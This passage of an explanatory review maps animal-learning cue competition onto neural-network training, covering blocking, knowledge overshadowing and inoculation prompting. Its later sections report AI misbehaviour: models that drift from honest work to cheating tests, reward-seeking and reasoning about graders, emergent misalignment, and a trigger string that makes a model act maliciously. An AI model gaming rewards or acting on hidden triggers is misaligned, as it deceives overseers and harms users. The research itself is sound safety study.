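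Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum values and weight decay values but found no settings that helped. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates do make networks more robust to misleading features, so the earlier failure may be specific to the data Shah and colleagues used.

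Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied how predictive the easier of two features was. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from the first half, but the hard feature in the second half required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature was right 90% of the time throughout. When the easy feature was right half the time, no better than chance, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network used the hard one less. When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, although an ideal classifier would have followed the hard feature whenever the two disagreed.

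In the control condition, the easy feature is useless. The result also resembles Wagner's relative validity effect, in which animals responded less to a cue when the other cues presented with it were informative.

Simplicity is harder to measure outside such artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers relied on partly artificial datasets because they had no general definition of a feature. In language models, the bias may not favour what people consider simple. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models inferring a mathematical function from examples in a prompt tend towards rougher functions than people would expect.

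### How easily a network can extract a feature

Simplicity and magnitude are properties of the data, but which features are easy also depends on the network. Hermann and Lampinen measured this in untrained networks. They generated pictures of shapes with different colours and textures, passed them through the networks, and used a linear classifier, called a decoder, to identify each property from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

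They then trained networks on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well. Colour dominated shape, and shape dominated texture, as the decoders had suggested. In some layers, shape became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label. Networks trained to classify shape while colour varied at random represented shape well, despite having seen fewer pictures (3,430 compared with 4,900). Lack of exposure therefore cannot explain why shape was weaker after joint training with colour. These tests measure what the networks represented, which may not be what they used to choose a label.

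#### Extractability and evidence in language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how easily pretrained language models learn a single feature, which is similar to measuring how fast an animal learns about a cue presented alone. They trained a model to detect the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the labels using the model's predictions as it learned. This number is roughly the area under the loss curve. A feature that needs few bits is highly extractable.

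The researchers considered a target feature, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. They varied the share of counterexamples in the training data, meaning examples that had the spurious feature without the target and carried the opposite label. They call this share the evidence against the spurious feature.

In the first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. One target feature, the presence of a 1, was about as easy to extract, taking about 290 bits compared with 360 for the spurious feature. The network learned to use this target and made no errors, even when only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. Another target, whether the first and last numbers matched, took about 398,000 bits, and the network failed to use it even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

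The second experiment used 20 sets of English sentences, each with a different pair of features. For example, a model might have to judge whether the verb agreed with its subject when the grammatical sentences also tended to be longer. The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to reach near-perfect performance. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, both pretrained language models. In most cases, relative extractability predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone, as one would expect if the features compete.

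BERT and T5 both scored above 99% on every target feature in isolation, so the targets were not too hard to learn. The evidence for strict overshadowing is indirect because the researchers mainly tested sentences with only the spurious feature, as sentences with only the target feature were often difficult to write. They also note that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, and suggest testing this by changing a feature's extractability with extra training before fine-tuning.

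In conditioning terms, a counterexample presents the spurious cue alone without the outcome. The Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts that even a small share of such trials eventually reduces the spurious cue's associative strength to 0 and raises the target's to 1, so the amount of evidence should affect only the speed of learning. The models may therefore need more evidence because training was short, or because they memorised the counterexamples, as with the exceptions in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

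Pretraining can also change which feature overshadows the other. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) first tested whether the language model RoBERTa could learn each feature alone, then fine-tuned it on data in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one predicted the label equally well. It concluded that pretraining can teach a model to favour grammatical features, but only with abundant data. This resembles the finding by Alcalá and colleagues that experience can protect a category from overshadowing.

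#### Reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted the design to reinforcement learning with GPT-2. The model continued short prompts based on film reviews. It received a reward for positive text if the target feature was present and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above six out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

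With no counterexamples in training, models earned more reward on prompts that separated the target feature from the spurious one when the target was relatively easy to extract. In three tasks with progressively harder target features, the models needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, respectively, to do well on prompts with only the spurious feature.

Results on prompts with only the target feature were mixed. When the target was very hard to extract and counterexamples were common, one model seemed to use neither feature and always write negative text. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe only training runs that partly succeeded.

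### Recent work on fine-tuning

These experiments used small models and single labels. Researchers have since studied features that affect whole responses, and where a model's reliance on them comes from. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats correlations learned in pretraining and those introduced by fine-tuning as separate problems. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, pretraining determines how extractable a feature is, and the fine-tuning data provide the evidence for or against it.

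A feature's salience is not fixed. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* found that further training can move a model towards kinds of function it previously treated as unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning showed signs of overfitting, while the changes from reinforcement learning seemed to generalise better. Salience measurements made before fine-tuning may therefore become outdated during a long run.

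*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with unwanted traits that a model learns along with a task. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. In another example, fine-tuning on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts made a model's answers more right-leaning on unrelated political topics.

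The paper's method looks for the correlated trait without labels for it, then removes the part of each gradient that would make the model rely more on that trait. This cut the political drift by more than half, and the financial content of the advice was better than with any of the comparison methods.

Overshadowing is one possible explanation for the better advice. If the model had been reducing its loss by learning the political slant instead of the financial content, removing the slant would leave more error for it to reduce by learning the content. Alternatively, the political material may have made the answers worse. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on equally good but politically balanced advice would help distinguish the two explanations.

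### Frequency and "knowledge overshadowing"

A feature can also have an advantage because it is common, as in the gradient starvation that Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed, where the common and the rare feature predicted the same label. The best-known use of "overshadowing" for language models, however, concerns features that predict different answers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, consider a prompt with two conditions, A and B. They say that A overshadows B if the model answers almost as if B were missing:

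p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, a model called OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Its training data reportedly mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones not at all. With no examples, the model could not have learned to link "female" with "AI scientist" even without a competing feature, so this cannot be overshadowing in the sense used in animal learning.

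Their controlled experiments did include the rare combination. They fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one kind of statement was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They then divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it correctly gave that answer to the common question. The table shows this relative hallucination rate:

| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
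|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, when an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia-160M, random sequences | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposed a formula for this rate, R, after training models from scratch on artificial data:

R = α log(P/P₀)

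Here P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. The paper gives formulas of the same form for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to its distinctive part.

Under this law, every doubling of P adds the same amount to the rate. The earlier fine-tuning results fit this only roughly. In the table's three rows, going from 25:1 to 50:1 adds 8.4, 8.4 and 18.4 percentage points, and going from 50:1 to 100:1 adds 11.7, 6.6 and 3.2. Model size also had a weak effect in the earlier experiments with random sequences. The average rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for one more than 17 times as large, with almost no change among the sizes in between.

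#### A different kind of competition

The 2025 paper illustrates the training data with the common phrase "Happy New Year" and the rare phrase "Happy Groundhog Day". "Happy" appears in both, while "New" and "Groundhog" determine how each phrase ends. If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the shared word has influenced the prediction more than the informative one.

In animal overshadowing, the stronger cue reduces the error it shares with the weaker cue as it gains strength, but here the rare examples keep a large error. Suppose a learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner equation has seen only "Happy New Year", and "Happy" and "New" have each reached a strength of 0.5 for "Year". When "Happy Groundhog Day" first appears, the learner predicts "Year" with a strength of 0.5 and "Day" with a strength of 0. The errors are therefore −0.5 for "Year" and 1 for "Day", so the strengths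 of "Groundhog" change quickly whenever it appears. With enough examples, the learner completes both phrases correctly, whatever the ratio between them.

According to the equation, the mistakes come from too little training on the rare phrase, whereas in overshadowing the weaker cue stays weak permanently. The result is also the opposite of relative validity, in which informative cues suppress a shared cue.

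An experimenter could look for strict overshadowing by training a second model on the rare cue without the shared words, using the same number of examples and updates, and then testing both models on the rare cue alone. The relative hallucination rate cannot replace this comparison because its baseline is the same model's performance on common facts.

The effect of length is more like animal overshadowing. With the frequencies held constant, models made more mistakes when the distinctive words made up less of the prompt, much as the image classifier made little use of the smaller of two shapes.

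Too little training does not fully explain overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without parts of the prompt, then amplified the difference when generating an answer. This improved accuracy by 27.9% on their own test without further training, so the models had learned more about the rare conditions than their ordinary answers showed.

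## Blocking across stages of training

Unlike overshadowing, blocking needs at least two stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used a design close to Kamin's with agents that look for objects in mazes. They draw on the Rescorla-Wagner model to explain the results.

### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each maze was a new eight-by-eight grid in which about a fifth of the squares were walls. The agent, a network with 4.8 million weights, received a picture of the maze and moved one square at a time. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. An episode ended at the goal or after 200 moves. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which made 12 possible goals.

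Some of the 298 agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Others then trained on a second goal for another 3 million, for example a red cross after a red diamond. In some runs, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

Brown and Young then tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. They ran each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

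They summarised these choices by scoring each object with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. The larger the gap between two scores, the more often the agent should go to the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near ties. The average score of all objects that share a feature, such as all the red ones, measures how strongly that feature attracts the agent. Brown and Young call this average the agent's value for the feature, and it corresponds to associative strength.

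### What the agents carried over

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses went for crosses much more than for red objects, but one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red objects, so a diamond is a less salient shape than a cross. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least effect of all. This looks like overshadowing, but every goal had both a colour and a shape, so there was no agent trained on colour alone for comparison.

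Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage. Those trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had led to reward for 3 million steps.

The result closest to blocking came from pairs of goals that shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Its value for red had grown instead. The same pattern held on average across all the two-stage agents trained without distractors. Agents also often valued crosses much less when the cross came second than when it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features.

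The table sets one of these comparisons beside Kamin's experiment:

| | Kamin's rats | Brown and Young's agents |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Noise | Red diamond |
| Second stage | Noise and light | Red cross |
| Control | No first stage | Blue diamond first, then red cross |
| Test | Light alone | Crosses of every colour, each paired with other objects |

The control is better than Kamin's in that both groups of agents had the same amount of training. But the first stage is weaker, because red shared credit for the reward with the diamond and so predicted the reward less completely than Kamin's noise predicted the shock.

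A third difference could have worked against blocking. An agent that already pursues red objects will reach red crosses from the start of the second stage, which gives it more pairings of crosses with reward. In Miller and Shettleworth's model of rats in an enclosure, such extra pairings offset cue competition, but the suppression still appeared in the mazes.

### The latent policy gradient model

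Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The simplest version gives each feature a value. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the model takes the probability that the agent reaches it to be:

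p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ)

During each simulated training stage, the values change by gradient ascent, which moves them in the direction that raises this quantity:

J = p + τh(p)

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. In the second term, h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The constant τ sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, v would grow indefinitely, as weights do under cross-entropy loss.

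With equally salient features, each step changes the value of both the goal's features in proportion to:

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p)

Learning therefore stops when a goal's value, v, reaches 1/τ. The best-fitting τ was 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of about 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches that goal about 81% of the time.

This is very close to the Rescorla-Wagner equation. The limit 1/τ corresponds to λ, the object's value to ΣV, and 1 − τv to the prediction error. The factor p(1 − p) affects only the speed of learning, much as β does.

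#### A worked example

Suppose all features are equally salient, their values start at zero, and units are chosen so that 1/τ = 1. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so only 0.5 remains to be learned. Red and cross each gain half of that, which puts red at 0.75 and cross at 0.25.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
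| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both red goals mixed together | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

These numbers show persistence, suppression and the effect of order. The diamond keeps its 0.5 through the second stage because training does not update absent features. The blocking index for the cross, measured against the blue-diamond control, is 0.5. If red could appear without a shape in the first stage, as Kamin's noise appeared without the light, red would reach 1, the cross would gain nothing and the index would be 1.

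#### The saliency matrix

The full model adds a table of numbers, S, called the saliency matrix. It converts the hidden numbers, w, into feature values, Sw. If φ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, the goal's value is φ·Sw. Training to convergence without a distractor then gives:

new w = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the value still to be learned. Training on this goal moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, and the denominator scales the step so that the goal ends with a value of exactly 1/τ. All the settings of w that give the goal this value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage starts from there and moves w to the nearest point on another surface. A linear model is sensitive to the order of training because it also moves to the closest solution at each stage.

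The product SSᵀ shows what the matrix contributes. Its diagonal entries act as saliences: 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a plus or a ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black. The other entries measure what Brown and Young call feature confusion, in which training on one feature changes the value of another. The entry for cross and ring is −1.5, so training on a cross makes rings less attractive. In the Rescorla-Wagner equation, by contrast, training never changes the strength of an absent cue.

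If we put the fitted matrix into the formula and again start the values at zero, the suppression is slightly stronger than in the simple example. The cross ends at 0.25 times the goal's final value after a red diamond and 0.65 times after a blue diamond, which gives a blocking index of 0.61.

### How much the order of stages matters

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler variants. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction):

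| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that considers only the last goal does much worse than the full model, so the earlier stage matters. The order of the stages matters far less, at least for the overall fit, since a model that treats them as simultaneous does almost as well as one that keeps them in order.

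The worked example suggests why. Mixing the two red goals already lowers the cross from 0.5 to 0.33, because red earns reward with both shapes. Training on the red diamond first lowers it only a little further, to 0.25. Much of what looks like blocking here would therefore occur without stages. The overall fit also dilutes the effect of order, because 48 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had goals with no feature in common, and order should make little difference for those agents.

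Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, from a single random starting point, so a result for any one pair of goals could be due to chance. The averages over many pairs are more reliable. All the agents used the same image-processing architecture and learning algorithm (PPO) in one kind of maze. Colour might well be more salient than shape in a different architecture.

### Other ways that early training can hinder later learning

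Poor learning in a second stage can also come from loss of plasticity rather than blocking. Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to adapt to new data as training goes on, and Brown and Young describe their results as consistent with it. Researchers have linked it to "dormant" neurons, which have almost stopped responding to any input.

In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues introduced the term "primacy bias" for the outsized influence of early experience on reinforcement learning agents. An agent may fit its first few experiences so closely that it makes poor use of later ones.

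A warm start means beginning training from already trained weights instead of random ones. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams reported in 2020 that networks given a warm start on part of a dataset and then trained on all of it can do worse on new examples than networks trained on all of it from random weights, even when both fit the training examples equally well.

Forgetting weakens what the network learned in the first stage. It can be mistaken for blocking if the tested feature was already present in that stage, because a weak response might mean that the network learned about the feature and later forgot it.

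These effects predict different patterns:

| Effect | When the new feature suffers | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Only when a feature that already predicts the outcome accompanies it | Good performance from the start of the second stage |
| Loss of plasticity | After long training of any kind | Slow learning of every new task |
| Primacy bias | When early experience was a poor guide to the later task | Performance stays poor despite better data |
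| Warm-start effect | After training on part of the data, whichever features it contained | A good fit to training examples but worse results on new ones of the same kind |
| Forgetting | It need not suffer | A falling response to features from the first stage |

A blocked network should do well on new examples of the same kind, because the old feature still works there. It fails only on examples that lack the old feature.

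Brown and Young's controls make a general loss of plasticity an unlikely explanation for the weak value of crosses. Agents that started with a blue diamond had trained for just as long, yet they learned to value crosses. Some agents also began the second stage without any drop in reward, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued. Blocking predicts this, whereas a network that had become slow to adapt should have had trouble learning the new goal.

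Forgetting can also weaken blocking if the old feature loses its influence while the new one is still competing with it. *The Path Not Taken* argues that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a language model's weights and causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. If so, features learned before reinforcement learning should still be able to block new ones.

### Pretraining as the first stage

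Current language models go through pretraining, then a middle stage that overlaps with supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning (Lambert, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, 2026). In principle, what a model learns in the first two stages could block learning in the third.

This is hard to test with a proper control. Repeating pretraining is expensive, and the middle stage of training now includes examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Lambert considers it unclear whether any base model with minimal step-by-step reasoning ability still exists, so an experimenter may not find a naive learner.

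According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing than the pretraining that comes before it. Blocking that lasts through a short fine-tuning run might not last through that much training, although the earlier cross-entropy example showed that some blocking can survive very large amounts of further training.

The stages also aren't always separate. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* points out that developers often alternate between several rewards and supervised examples, typically to prevent forgetting. The more often they switch between these, the closer training comes to the mixed row of the worked example, where order has no effect.

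#### When two behaviours earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, the nearest counterpart to a prediction error is the advantage, which is the reward for a response minus the average reward for the model's responses. If every response already earns full reward, every advantage is zero and learning stops, even if the model has never tried another approach that works equally well.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates what happens before that point. Each update to a behaviour is proportional to the behaviour's advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose a model solves a task one way on 10% of attempts, solves it a second way on 5%, and fails on the other 85%. Both solutions have the same advantage, but the first comes up twice as often, so training strengthens it twice as much. Under this rule, by the time the failure rate falls to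 1%, the model uses the first solution on 94.6% of attempts and the second on 4.4%.

The model uses the second solution less often after training than before, although that solution earned full reward every time. This resembles blocking by an earlier training stage that had made the first solution more familiar. But the two solutions also compete because the model can give only one response at a time, whereas a rat can fear both a noise and a light. The model may therefore still be good at the second solution even if it rarely uses it. To find out, an experimenter would have to disallow the first solution and measure how well the model does without it.

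Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to work honestly. With further training it switches to cheating, because honest work earns only 80% of the available reward. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, a cue that predicts only 0.8 of the outcome leaves an error of 0.2, which strengthens a competing cue. A good habit learned at an earlier stage therefore gives only temporary protection if a bad one earns more reward. Geodesic stresses that these simulations don't prove that language models behave the same way.

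### Why general strategies spread

Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for language-model agents now involves about a million environments. This variety may affect which strategies the models learn. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high score, a strategy that can work in many environments. Apollo Research's later *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models.

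Part of the reason is the number of updates. If 10,000 updates are split equally across 100 environments, a skill that works in only one environment gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can gain from all 10,000.

The Rescorla-Wagner equation gives a similar result even without a limit on training. Suppose every example contains one feature shared by all environments and one local feature found only in its own environment. All are equally salient, start at zero and always come with reward. Every gain in a local feature comes with an equal gain in the shared one, so with n environments the shared feature ends at n/(n + 1):

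| Environments | Shared feature | Each local feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

This result is compatible with relative validity, in which informative companions weaken the response to a common cue. Wagner's common cue came with food only half the time, whereas the shared feature here always comes with reward. If the shared feature is rewarded in only half of the environments and the local features indicate which half, the equation gives it a strength of n/[2(n + 1)]. With two local features, its strength is 1/3, the figure derived earlier for Wagner's informative group. With 100, it is 0.495. Having more local features therefore weakens the suppression, and the shared feature's strength approaches the average reward that comes with it.

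*Physics of RL* explores the idea with its own mathematical model. It divides a language model's responses into those that involve reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) and those that rely on local skill. Reward-seeking becomes more common while it earns more reward than local skill does, and stops growing if local skill catches up. When reward-seeking transfers between environments and local skill hardly does, enough added environments let reward-seeking dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes. These results depend on assumptions, especially that reward-seeking earns more at first, and the post calls for experiments with small language models to check the results.

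A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a learner whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tends to accompany high-quality actions becomes more common, and one that tends to accompany low-quality actions becomes rarer. The simulation follows the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success.

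The simulation tracks how often the trait appears. Training raises the probability of whole actions, including any traits they carry, so this frequency doesn't show whether quality, the better predictor of reward, suppresses the trait in the way relative validity might suggest. Testing for cue competition would require checking whether the trait still appears when the model can't produce high quality, or whether high quality still appears when the model can't produce the trait.

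Covariance with reward isn't always a reliable predictor either. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that responses can grow longer during reinforcement learning even when longer responses earn less on average. The starting model's weights make some changes in behaviour 10 to 100 times easier than most others, and if the easiest change increases both length and reward, it can outweigh the rest. Ease of change plays much the same role here as the saliency matrix in the maze model.

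*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about its grader over the course of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The paper uses four versions of the model from this run to test whether its behaviour also became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The increase in reasoning fits the idea that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, but a single run can't separate the effect of varied environments from that of longer training.

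## Preventing an unwanted trait by explaining it in advance

Blocking can keep a network from learning something useful, but developers can also use it on purpose. Training examples often combine a behaviour that developers want with one they don't, such as fluent code that cheats on its tests. If something else present during training already predicts the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Developers can then remove that predictor before anyone uses the model.

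### Bias-only models

In 2019, before today's chatbots, Christopher Clark and colleagues and, separately, He He and colleagues applied this idea to tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the examples often used words like "not" in the second sentence when it contradicted the first, so a classifier could guess many labels from the second sentence alone.

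Both groups first trained a bias-only model, which had access only to the shortcut. They then froze it and trained a main model alongside it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

combined probability ∝ b × m

Here b is the bias-only model's probability for the label and m is the main model's, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. After training, the researchers used the main model by itself.

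Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding the models' scores, so the two models share one prediction error, as the noise and the light do in the Rescorla-Wagner equation. Suppose there are two labels and the untrained main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.95, the combined probability is also 0.95, so the main model's error signal is 0.05, compared with 0.5 if it were training alone. If the shortcut misleads the bias-only model into giving the correct label only 0.05, the error signal is 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

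Someone has to identify the shortcut before the method can be used. The main model also tends to do worse on ordinary test data, where the shortcut still works, and it may fail to learn legitimate evidence that the bias-only model used. Clark and colleagues tried a version in which the main model learned how much to rely on the bias-only model for each example. Later researchers replaced the hand-designed bias-only model with a small or briefly trained network, assuming that whatever such a network learns is likely to be a shortcut.

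### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting replaces the bias-only model with a sentence of text. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and leaves the request out when the model is in use. Two separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

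In one experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers and tested it on unrelated chat messages. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish.", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never capitalised its responses.

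The answers were the same in every run, so the prompt determined which habit the model carried over. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less often, so the separation wasn't perfect. This side effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The method also works when the two traits never occur together. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French, and the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

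#### Emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment using three datasets: insecure code, answers that game a scoring rule, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Training on each one made models misbehave on unrelated questions. The single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this in all three cases.

The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt describes general malice rather than the narrow behaviour. In blocking terms, the prompt predicts only part of the target, so the error on the rest remains.

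The prompt's meaning matters. One effective prompt mentioned that the model's code often contained a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not reduce emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts that elicited the trait also worked better than placebos in three models with 6.9 billion weights each. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in these models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

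A prompt can also predict *when* a trait will appear. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 12,000 coding examples and marked the insecure half with a special string of characters. A model trained on this data misbehaved whenever the string appeared. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when it sees "an unusual token" prevented most of this, even though it did not name the string. A prompt that simply called the assistant evil worked much less well, perhaps because it also predicted misbehaviour on the 6,000 secure examples.

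The same reasoning may explain why, in an earlier experiment, models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in each example had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues propose that the request acts as an inoculation prompt, because it gives an innocent reason for the insecure code.

### Do stronger prompts suppress more?

In the earlier formula, the blocking index equals the associative strength that the first cue has gained by the time the second cue appears. If inoculation works like blocking, the more strongly a prompt produces a trait before fine-tuning, the more it should suppress that trait afterwards. A prompt that already produces 80% of the behaviour in the training data should remove about 80% of what the model would otherwise learn.

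Wichers and colleagues tested the general form of this prediction. They measured how strongly various prompts elicited an unwanted behaviour from the original model, and then how well each prompt worked for inoculation:

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Code that passes only the test shown | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
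| Replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |

All four correlations are in the direction that blocking predicts. However, some prompts were neutral or irrelevant, and these did little to elicit the trait or suppress it. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, rather than suppression that increases steadily with how strongly a prompt elicits the trait.

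Some prompts don't fit the prediction. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Three prompts elicited a lot of agreement but suppressed it poorly. Conversely, none of the prompts made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat when writing code, yet several prevented it from learning to cheat.

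Wichers and colleagues attribute this last exception to the base model's inability to follow instructions. The fine-tuning examples used a chat format, so the model may have learned early in training to follow the prompt, and the prompt could then block further learning. This would be closer to Kamin's account of overshadowing as blocking within a single phase. The prompt's meaning still mattered, since unrelated instructions worked much less well.

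#### Prompts that predict too much

A member of the research team gives a different explanation in a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*. In this view, the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the tendency to misbehave.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner equation, a prompt that exaggerates an unwanted trait could leave a model less prone to the trait than it was before fine-tuning. If the prompt predicts the trait with a strength of 1.2 and the examples show it with a strength of 1, the error is −0.2. Training then reduces the strength of everything present, including the model's general tendency to show the trait.

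An inoculation prompt might also do harm, because most real datasets consist mainly of good examples, and the prompt predicts more of the unwanted trait than these examples show. Wichers and colleagues added their prompts to clean data and found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

#### Longer training

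In preliminary experiments with the coding and Reddit data, inoculation became less effective as training went on. Wichers and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. Another possible cause is cross-entropy loss, under which the blocking index falls slowly as training continues. Testing how strongly the prompt elicits the trait at several points in training would help distinguish the two explanations. If the prompt still elicits the trait strongly while the trait leaks into ordinary answers, the model has not simply lost its original understanding of the prompt.

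### Use in reinforcement learning

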